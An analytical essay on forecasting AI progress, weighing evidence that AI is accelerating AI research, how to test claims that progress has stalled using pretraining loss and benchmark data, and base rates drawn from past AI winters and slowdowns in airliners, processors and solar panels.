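If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Effective compute grows as algorithms improve and training compute increases. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, their logarithmic growth rates are about 1.8 and 1.4, which add up to 3.2. Doubling the total to 6.4 without faster compute growth requires 5.0 from algorithms, or 2.8 times the previous rate, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and multiply together, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or about eightfold. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it, Cotra arrives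 at 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks the current figure might be about ten times. This would be like every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is much more than a team of ten usually achieves. In Kwa's simpler model, it would mean AI has already automated 90% of the work. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone, unless "automated" includes a lot of closely supervised work.

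The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so the rough match between 12 and Cotra's figure of ten is only weak evidence that either is right.

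Earlier evidence gives good reasons to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, which IBM described, 16 experienced developers did real tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed or barred at random. AI made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are now far better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed. METR (2026) also objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

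The trial has become hard to repeat because many developers now refuse to work without AI (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Those still willing to join a comparison group are unlikely to be typical.

AI could still be speeding up research even if the self-reports are badly wrong. If the 12-fold figure is three times too high, the true gain in labour is fourfold. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold gain doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

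### Eight times the code

Counting code seems more objective than asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

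Coding is only part of the job. Suppose it originally took half of a researcher's time, and the rest went on choosing questions, reading results and talking to colleagues. If research output is the product of the square roots of code and other work, a common assumption in economics, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives

√8 ≈ 2.8

times the research. If coding was only a quarter of the job, the answer drops to 1.7. Code from AI may also be longer than a person's. If half of it is padding, the eightfold rise is really fourfold, and the first answer falls to 2.

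A stricter assumption is that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even free, instant code could then only double the number of projects, since the other half of the work would take as long as before. But a commenter on Kwa's analysis points out that useful code couldn't more than double either. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers now use code in ways they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as testing weak ideas because testing takes little effort. Another possibility raised there is that teams test more ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to.

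A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would raise the pace of algorithmic progress about 1.7-fold and overall progress about 1.4-fold. The code figures for the spring are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but they don't show that its pace doubled, and they don't cover the stronger models that Anthropic finished over the summer.

### The case against a runaway loop

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that AI speeds up research to some extent, but they disagree about whether the speed-up compounds. Cotra notes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's description, two years' worth of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks, but the evidence supports at best the first of these steps.

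Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the model above, this puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help would eventually raise the growth rate by only 11 to 25%. METR's estimates imply that AI has already raised the rate at Anthropic by about 70%. Both can be true if Anthropic is having a temporary burst, in which suddenly useful AI finds the easy ideas before the rising difficulty catches up. Otherwise Naam's estimate is too low. One of Naam's supporting arguments, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, is much weaker now than when Naam made it in September.

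Naam's argument is stronger for real research. Naam reports that agents inside Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, which is even shorter than at OpenAI. People still have to combine such short tasks into research. But METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI assisting people, which doesn't require agents to work alone for days.

Running more agents might not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large numbers of agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, with about 10,000 agents, appears to conflict with this view. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and patiently collecting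 easy gains. The comparison only partly holds, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing whether a new training method works at full scale may require a training run costing many millions of dollars.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, mainly objects that progress depends heavily on experiments and argues that more thinking can't fully replace the compute they need. If experiments take up a quarter of a project's time and nothing can shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it at most four times as quickly. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance.

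The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones and stop failing ones early. This is plausible, and METR didn't expect experiment compute to become a major bottleneck within a year. But these savings have limits, and a year without a bottleneck is weak evidence about 2030. Lambert (2026) takes a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting AI tools to bring at least a year of rapid progress without a fast takeoff.

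Garicano and Imas reach a similar conclusion from spending data. According to Noahpinion, each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas are probably getting harder to find. A runaway loop is still possible, because AI's contribution to research might grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

In 2027 forecasters can check whether the gains reported by Anthropic's staff are rising faster than the company's index. If staff report ever larger gains while the index keeps growing at about 1.9 times the old rate, the extra effort is probably being offset by ideas getting harder to find, and the loop is probably below its tipping point. If the index speeds up again, and neither a burst of spending nor one unusually large model explains it, the loop may be above the tipping point. A similar speed-up at OpenAI and Google would be stronger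 evidence, particularly if those companies publish the kind of data that Anthropic withheld.

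## Testing a claim that progress has stalled

Since GPT-4 came out, people have announced several times that AI progress has stalled. Often they were right that something had stopped rising, and their only mistake was to conclude that AI as a whole had stopped improving.

AI development has four layers that can flatten separately.

| Layer | What a plateau looks like | How it can happen while AI keeps improving |
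|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training runs stop getting bigger | Developers lack chips, or find a cheaper way to improve models |
| Pretraining loss | New base models predict text no better | The gains come from reinforcement learning and reasoning |
| Benchmark scores | New models score the same as old ones | The test has become too easy |
| Usefulness to ordinary users | People can't tell the new model from the old one | Their requests were already easy |

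One can test a claim that progress has stalled by asking which layer stopped improving, for how long, and how the other layers changed over the same period. The cause also matters. A developer may have chosen to wait, run short of chips, botched a training run or reached a real limit, and the stall is likely to last only if the limit is real.

The length of the period matters because measurements are noisy. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 on its Capabilities Index, with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2. Two models with errors of that size must differ by about three points for the difference to mean much. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best models take two and a half months to gain three points, so a quarter without a measured gain is hardly evidence of a stall, though a year without one would be.

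### The claims of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from the biggest training runs at several companies. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the supply of internet text wasn't growing. Understanding AI pointed out that Sutskever had called the data situation "still quite good" while he was at OpenAI.

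These claims concerned inputs and pretraining, and outsiders had no loss figures to check them against. A training run can also disappoint because of a bug. Patel, in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, describes one that apparently spoiled GPT-4's early training. The software added up long lists of numbers at low precision, so once the running total got large, each further small number was lost to rounding. A different fault is rumoured to explain Meta's underwhelming Llama 4, whose training may have let the model use information from later in the text, which isn't available when it writes. Some of this is gossip, but it suggests a useful check. A real limit should affect every company that reaches the same scale, and it should remain after any bugs are fixed.

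GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm that progress had stalled. OpenAI had used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute for it as for GPT-4. The company's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of GPT-4o, its standard model, 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones. No preference would give a figure of 50%, so a large increase in compute had produced only a slight improvement in ordinary conversation.

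In mathematics the gain was much larger. On AIME, a hard American competition for school students, OpenAI reported 9% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-4.5. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, got 87%. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but poor value next to a model that had improved in a different way. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

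OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier main version of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and many people expected a correspondingly large improvement. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

Growth in the inputs layer had stopped, and Transformer gives two reasons why this looked temporary. First, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. By You's estimate, another hundredfold jump, to 10^27 operations, would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the stock, for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Second, researchers had found reasoning, which was a more efficient way to turn compute into ability.

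How good GPT-5 looked depended mostly on which model it was compared with. It scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.1 for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from less than four months earlier. That is a gain of about nine or ten points a year, which is somewhat slow, but noise could easily account for the difference. The improvement over GPT-4 was very large. In the figures Lee collected, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about three hours with GPT-5. Someone who used ChatGPT to write emails might not have noticed any improvement.

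People who thought GPT-5 was a letdown had a decent point about the two lower layers and about everyday use, but they were wrong to infer that the best systems had stopped improving. The fair conclusion in August 2025 was that progress had come to depend heavily on reinforcement learning and reasoning, and would be at risk if gains from those slowed before pretraining recovered.

### What OpenAI's loss series added

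Fifteen months later, OpenAI published the missing numbers. Loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and changed little through GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

Anthropic's Kaplan replied with the company's own loss curve and argued against relying on loss alone. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

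| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. The pattern was similar but smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore got large gains from what they did after pretraining.

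In the table, GPT-4.5 is the model that had clearly improved in pretraining, although many people took it as proof that pretraining had hit a wall. More compute still lowered the loss and raised the score by ten points over GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning raised the score by more. OpenAI did have a flat stretch of almost three years on this measure. That came at least partly from what the company chose to train, because training GPT-4.5 had already lowered the loss.

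Loss then fell to about 0.76 for the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results, ending the flat stretch, and it is lower still for an unreleased internal model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, excluding the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one.

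Epoch AI's index rose at about 12 points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and at about 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, when the loss fell seven times faster. The second period is only three months long, so its exact rate means little, but ability scores did not rise anywhere near seven times faster. Forecasters who ignored the flat loss in 2025 were right to do so, and they should be just as careful about reading the later steep fall as a sign of faster progress.

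gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks an ordinary explanation much like OpenAI's own is the one to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then applied them all at once in a model known as Spud, around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research arriving together. After that, OpenAI had plenty of unused computing capacity to scale up into.

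If gw is right, the slow and fast periods should be averaged together. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, or a little over 0.04 a year. That would be a better guess at the sustainable rate than 0.156 a year, and is about a quarter of it. OpenAI also reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, so the next few might beat the average, but they can't get the one-time gain from years of delayed research again.

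### How far to trust the curve

Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact deserves a proper check, because two features of the data could produce one.

The first possible explanation is a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how the text is cut. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a file is 910, and the file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. The loss is 0.91 with the old tokenizer and about 0.96 with the new one, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected change could have hidden a real improvement in GPT-4o and made the start of the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI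 changed tokenizers again.

The other problem is that the test text is a small sample, as OpenAI admits, and is all code from one company. A model could get better at predicting it without any broad gain in ability if training shifted towards similar code or some of the test text leaked into the training data.

A result from Microsoft makes it less likely that leakage explains the entire fall in loss. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test, with the same tokenizer, and got a loss of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless Microsoft also trained on OpenAI's private code, a model can reach a loss near 0.82 without leakage. There is no similar outside check on the further fall to 0.76.

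*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's November 2026 internal model has a much lower loss than its best public model and is markedly more capable. The sizes of the two companies' losses can't be compared, but an error in OpenAI's test wouldn't lower Anthropic's curve. The recent improvement in pretraining is probably real, but the figure of seven depends on 13 data points, a break date chosen to fit them and possibly an uncorrected tokenizer.

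A future plateau in loss would also be hard to interpret because loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 cut the avoidable part from 0.31 to 0.16, or almost in half. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall cut the avoidable part by only a quarter. OpenAI expects progress in loss to look slower near the floor even as each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but a company whose pretraining had stopped working could use the same explanation as an excuse. Only evidence from the other layers could distinguish the two cases.

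### The current case for diminishing returns

The argument that progress has stalled has improved since people cited GPT-4.5. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere before co-founding Adaption Labs, makes a careful version of it in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or so before, as when Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat Falcon with 180 billion. This wouldn't happen if compute alone determined ability. Much of the improvement comes from better data, further training after pretraining, and more computation when the model answers.

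Hooker's argument is a strong case against forecasting AI from the size of training runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models support it, since they came from fairly small training runs. The argument is a weaker case for a stall, because the better methods Hooker describes are themselves progress. It also does not show that large models have stopped being useful. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and OpenAI credits part of its 2026 improvement to compute.

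Optimists face a harder question about where the better methods come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed for the same performance to a twelfth, and better recipes cut it to a little over a quarter. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

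If most of the progress has come from better data, pretraining could stall once developers have cleaned the available text as well as they can, unless synthetic data fills the gap. Patel and Han have no evidence that synthetic data won't fill it. They also warn that careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which have room to learn from messy text. The main value of new model designs, they add, may have been to make bigger training runs possible, which an experiment with tiny models can't measure. Someone on the OpenAI side of the argument would add that small gains in learning from data accumulate. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes a speaker who expected to keep "stacking data efficiency wins" of 10% or 20% and saw no reason to predict that progress would stop. Ten gains of 15% would multiply to about a fourfold improvement in data efficiency.

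Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. OpenAI's charts introducing o1 showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for training and for answering. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousandfold increase. Training is paid for once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Spending $1,000 on an answer might make sense for a mathematical proof, but it wouldn't for a customer's refund request. Rising costs could therefore stall gains in everyday usefulness well before they stall gains in the best scores, although the price of any given level of ability has been falling quickly.

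Gains are also weaker where success is hard to check. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed METR's study of whether software maintainers would accept AI-written fixes that had passed automatic tests. The 50% time horizon was 50 minutes when judged by the tests but 8 minutes when judged by maintainer acceptance. The reanalysis found a possible step up in acceptance rates towards the end of 2024 but no evidence of improvement since early 2025, even though test scores kept rising.

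In terms of the questions above, this claim is about usefulness over about a year in which benchmarks rose. It may well have been right. But the study dates from March 2026, and by October the success rates that OpenAI reports for its agents on real research tasks had at least doubled. The two measures differ too much for one to refute the other. Asking maintainers to judge fixes from late-2026 models would be a much better test than arguing about the old chart.

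Easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. In August 2026, METR (2026) examined the history of records on seven optimisation problems that a computer can score, including file compression, a chess program, matrix multiplication and the training of small neural networks. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, even in the two where AI had contributed to the records, whereas discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities had sped up. Perhaps people had already found most of the easy gains in these heavily studied problems. If that is the reason, the same could happen in AI research.

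This evidence supports a forecast of rising costs and uneven progress better than it supports a stall. In the second half of 2026, pretraining loss was falling at two companies, benchmark scores were climbing, and agents were completing more of the real work OpenAI gave them. The case for progress is weakest for usefulness in ordinary work, which also has the worst data. Naam may be right that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do on the job, and their ability there may still be rising, only more slowly.

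### What a real stall would look like

A stall in ability would show up in both benchmark scores and real work, at several companies, and last longer than one release cycle. The threshold set earlier, a gain of under five points on Epoch AI's index in two years, is a reasonable start, but a forecaster should also look for the following before calling it a stall.

- Compute kept growing. If training budgets were flat, the result shows what happens without more money, and ability might rise again when the money returns.
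- The tests still had room. The best models should be failing a good share of the tasks, and those tasks should be free of errors.
- New base models no longer helped. A company trains a clearly better pretrained model, applies its usual reinforcement learning, and gets a finished model no better than the last.
- More reinforcement learning and longer reasoning no longer helped either, including on tasks that a computer can check. Flat results on hard-to-judge work would be less surprising.
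- Agents stopped improving on a fixed set of real tasks, so that a change in what staff give them can't explain the result.
- Unreleased models were flat too. Otherwise the companies may simply be holding their best systems back.

The third and fourth observations would probably come first, mostly from people inside the companies. Outsiders might notice that each new model cost several times as much to run for a smaller gain, or that the gap between releases was growing with no announced reason. Either sign at one company could result from a bad training run, but it would be worrying to see both at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within the same year.

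If Anthropic's loss stays flat in early 2027, that would not be evidence of a technical limit, because the company has announced a delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a prediction that could prove wrong fairly soon. From 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, loss would reach 0.70 by the spring of 2027 at the recent rate, or in the first half of 2028 at the slower average rate since GPT-4. If loss reaches that range and the finished models are hardly better at anything, the link between pretraining and ability will have weakened badly. If loss is still above 0.70 at the end of 2028, despite larger training runs and no agreed pause, pretraining will have stalled again, and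 the next question will be whether reinforcement learning can again keep the other layers advancing.

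## Learning from earlier slowdowns in AI and other technologies

People who expect AI to stall often cite the two "AI winters" that most histories describe, when funding and interest collapsed. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began in the late 1980s. Forecasters can use such events to estimate a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The estimate depends heavily on which cases count as comparable, and on whether the earlier downturns were failures of the technology or of its funding.

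### The 1970s: search, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Early AI forecasts were bold. In 1958 the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in much less than 25 years.

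Most AI programs of the time worked by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three steps further in the same time. Because of this combinatorial explosion, methods that worked on a toy problem, such as stacking coloured blocks, failed on anything much larger.

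Perceptrons had a different limit, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in a 1969 book. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't be set to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The total is zero when both inputs are off, so the threshold must be at least zero. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, so their sum does too, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer can solve this problem. *A brief history of AI* (2021) notes that the result wasn't a general critique of neural networks, but it still contributed to cuts in their funding.

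In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he concluded in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that no part of the field had achieved the impact they had promised. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. At the time, some scientists were still writing to him that all-purpose intelligence could arrive in the 1980s.

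John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was about controlling it. He admitted that some colleagues had published predictions based on general methods that then failed. Lighthill was mostly right about the methods of 1972, but he thought recognising handwriting looked completely out of reach, and neural networks later did it routinely.

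Funding fell partly for other reasons. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, says the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from one laboratory in Edinburgh. During the Vietnam War, the US Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with direct military uses. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) explains that Congress repealed this rule after a year but the Pentagon kept its new policies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the main funder of American AI, went from spending about 60% of its computing research budget on basic research to spending about 60% on applied work. It also drastically cut funding for speech recognition when the research missed its targets.

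Whether this was a winter at all is disputed. Membership of the main American association for people interested in AI nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, in what should have been the worst years. Membership measures interest rather than progress, and the elite laboratories and British researchers did suffer, but this growth makes the period a poor example of a general collapse.

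### The 1980s: expert systems and Lisp machines

In the next boom, researchers took Lighthill's point about knowledge seriously and built expert systems. These stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which "knowledge engineers" wrote after interviewing the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this work, claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. The most famous system, XCON, worked out the parts needed for each computer ordered from the manufacturer DEC. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that XCON started with 480 rules, and that DEC credited it and a related system with saving over $40 million a year.

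Expert systems failed technically because they were brittle, with rules that broke down in situations the people who wrote them hadn't foreseen. The systems also needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Relational databases, which start-ups began selling at about the same time, became standard in business instead.

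The market for Lisp machines collapsed mainly for commercial reasons, so its collapse is not evidence that AI programs had stopped improving. These machines were expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts the market at $200 million in 1986. Ordinary workstations that could also run Lisp then became good enough at about half the price, and customers switched to them. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Its larger rival Symbolics, which had signed ten-year leases on offices it didn't need, lasted until 1993.

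Governments had made large promises as well. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme based on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the programme's main demonstration, a self-driving military vehicle, and later moved the money to scientific supercomputing.

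Total federal AI funding was slow to reflect the downturn of the late 1980s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that it rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, a year after the first Lisp machine bankruptcy. DARPA's funding for basic AI research, the part of the budget least tied to products, was a better warning, since it had already fallen from $44 million to $36 million between 1987 and 1988.

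At a 1984 conference, before the bust, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He called this unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

AI kept improving through the slump. Speech recognition advanced, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Research on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that mathematical limits made AI vulnerable before both downturns but didn't cause them on their own. That fits the record, and it means the winters are better evidence about how funding collapses than about how technical progress stalls.

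### Airliners, processors and solar panels

Technologies with long measured records are a better guide to stalls in performance.

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 207 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570, so airliner speed had been doubling about every 15 years. Airliners today fly about as fast as the 707, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Had the earlier trend continued, they would now fly at around 13,000 miles an hour. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Airliner speed had not reached an absolute limit, but it stalled for over 60 years because few customers would pay for more, even as flying became much cheaper and safer.

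Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, rose about 5,000-fold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and its 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Today's fastest desktop chips reach only about 6 gigahertz. Heat stopped the trend. Engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, but by the early 2000s they couldn't lower it much further. A faster clock then needed a higher voltage, and power use rose roughly with the cube of the speed.

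Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores running at 80% speed use about as much power as one at full speed, since 2 × 0.8³ is about 1, but they can do 1.6 times the work if the work divides neatly. The chips that train today's AI divide work among many more cores. Computing therefore kept improving after clock speed, its best-known measure, stalled. A forecast of continued growth would have been right for total computing power but wrong for clock speed. However, programmers had to rewrite their software, and tasks that couldn't be divided gained far less.

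After inflation, the price of solar panels fell from over $100 per watt in 1976 to under 40 cents in 2019, halving about every five years. It dropped by a fifth or a little more each time the total number of panels ever made doubled, so the trend depended on people continuing to buy them. In the mid-2000s a shortage of refined silicon stopped the fall for several years. Prices then fell sharply when new silicon factories opened, so a forecast in 2007 that the trend had ended would have been wrong. A long pause can come from one scarce input, and forecasters can recognise this by checking whether anyone is building more supply.

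### How today's boom differs from the earlier ones

The biggest difference between AI now and before earlier slowdowns is revenue. AI had few commercial products in 1973, so a small number of officials could cut off its funding. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn almost $90 billion a year, hundreds of times the Lisp machine market of 1986. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate AI investment at over $252 billion in 2024, and inflation explains only a little of the difference.

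AI also has far more users now. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, whereas at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems each week. These users can judge AI for themselves, so another Lighthill report would matter much less. But heavy use doesn't guarantee large benefits. Senator points out that expert systems often automated only a small part of a job, and that automating diagnosis did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. Critics of today's AI similarly complain that it is weak at messy, ordinary work.

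Progress in AI is much easier to measure now than it was in the 1970s. SHRDLU, a celebrated program from 1971, answered questions about toy blocks, but its creator later admitted that its impressive dialogue was carefully scripted. Today's benchmarks have serious faults, but outsiders can run many of them, and computers can check mathematical proofs. A technical failure would therefore be harder to hide for years behind a good demonstration.

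Today's AI boom most resembles earlier ones in its dependence on a few funders. In the 1960s DARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Today a handful of cloud companies make most of the investment, increasingly with borrowed money. Another downturn could easily begin with their finances while the technology is still improving. Even then, AI might recover quickly. Senator suggests that a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gentle return to realism, or in a technology that justifies the excitement. The internet justified the excitement despite the crash of its early companies.

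### How the choice of cases changes the odds

Suppose that a slowdown is equally likely to begin in any year of growth. If n slowdowns began during T years of growth, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

1 − e^(−5n/T)

The table applies this to several interpretations of the same history. In the table, the AI booms run from 1956 to 1974, 1980 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026.

| Cases counted | Slowdowns | Years of growth | Chance within five years |
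|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms, with both winters | 2 | 39 | 23% |
| AI booms, if the 1970s winter didn't happen | 1 | 45 | 11% |
| Airliner speed, clock speed and solar prices | 2 | 105 | 9% |
| The same three, counting solar's pause | 3 | 105 | 13% |
| Airliner speed, total computing power and solar prices | 1 | 127 | 4% |

Both earlier AI booms ended badly, but that 100% rate doesn't give the chance of a slowdown within a particular period. The AI rows count losses of money and interest, while the other rows count cases where a measure of performance stopped improving. The AI rows are therefore better suited to questions about investment, and the other rows to questions about what AI will be able to do.

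These numbers are uncertain because they rest on so few events. With two slowdowns in 39 years, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a slowdown within five years runs from 3% to 60%. The two winters also may not be independent. James Hendler, whose account appears in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), listed the American funding cuts of the 1970s among the causes of the 1980s winter.

Measuring the risk per doubling instead of per year changes the estimate even more. Airliner speed, clock speed and solar prices doubled or halved about 22 times in total, with two permanent stops. METR's time horizon would double almost 17 times in five years at its recent rate. On that basis, the chance of a stop within five years rises to 78%. This is probably too high, since doubling the length of a software task isn't comparable to doubling the speed of an aircraft. But the yearly figures are probably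 too low for something that grows this fast and uses up its inputs so quickly.

Airliners, processors and solar panels are famous because their histories are so clear. They illustrate slowdowns well, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often slowdowns happen. A fairer method is to take every technology in an existing data set with, say, 20 years of records and define a slowdown numerically before counting any. For example, a slowdown could be a growth rate that halves and stays there for three years. Setting the definition first makes it harder to drop solar's pause, or to swap clock speed for total computing power, to get a particular result.

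Hindsight makes past limits look more obvious than they were. Boeing designed the 747 to be able to carry freight, partly because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel. Intel expected the Pentium 4's design to reach about 10 gigahertz. Both companies' engineers were well informed and still wrong about the future of their own products, so today's AI developers could be just as wrong about where their trend ends.

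A one-in-four chance that progress in AI's abilities begins to slow within five years seems a reasonable starting estimate. It is higher than estimates based on yearly counts for other technologies, because AI is growing much faster, but far below the estimate based on doublings. The starting estimate rests on so little history that good evidence about AI itself should be able to change it substantially.

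## Judging whether the present approach has limits it cannot overcome

The starting estimate of one in four should rise a lot if someone shows that today's methods have a limit that engineering can't remove. Minsky and Papert found a real limit, but it applied only to single-layer perceptrons. Claims about the limits of today's AI are often too narrow in the same way. They may well be true of a network that only predicts the next token, but the systems people use also learn by reinforcement, reason at length, keep notes and run other programs.

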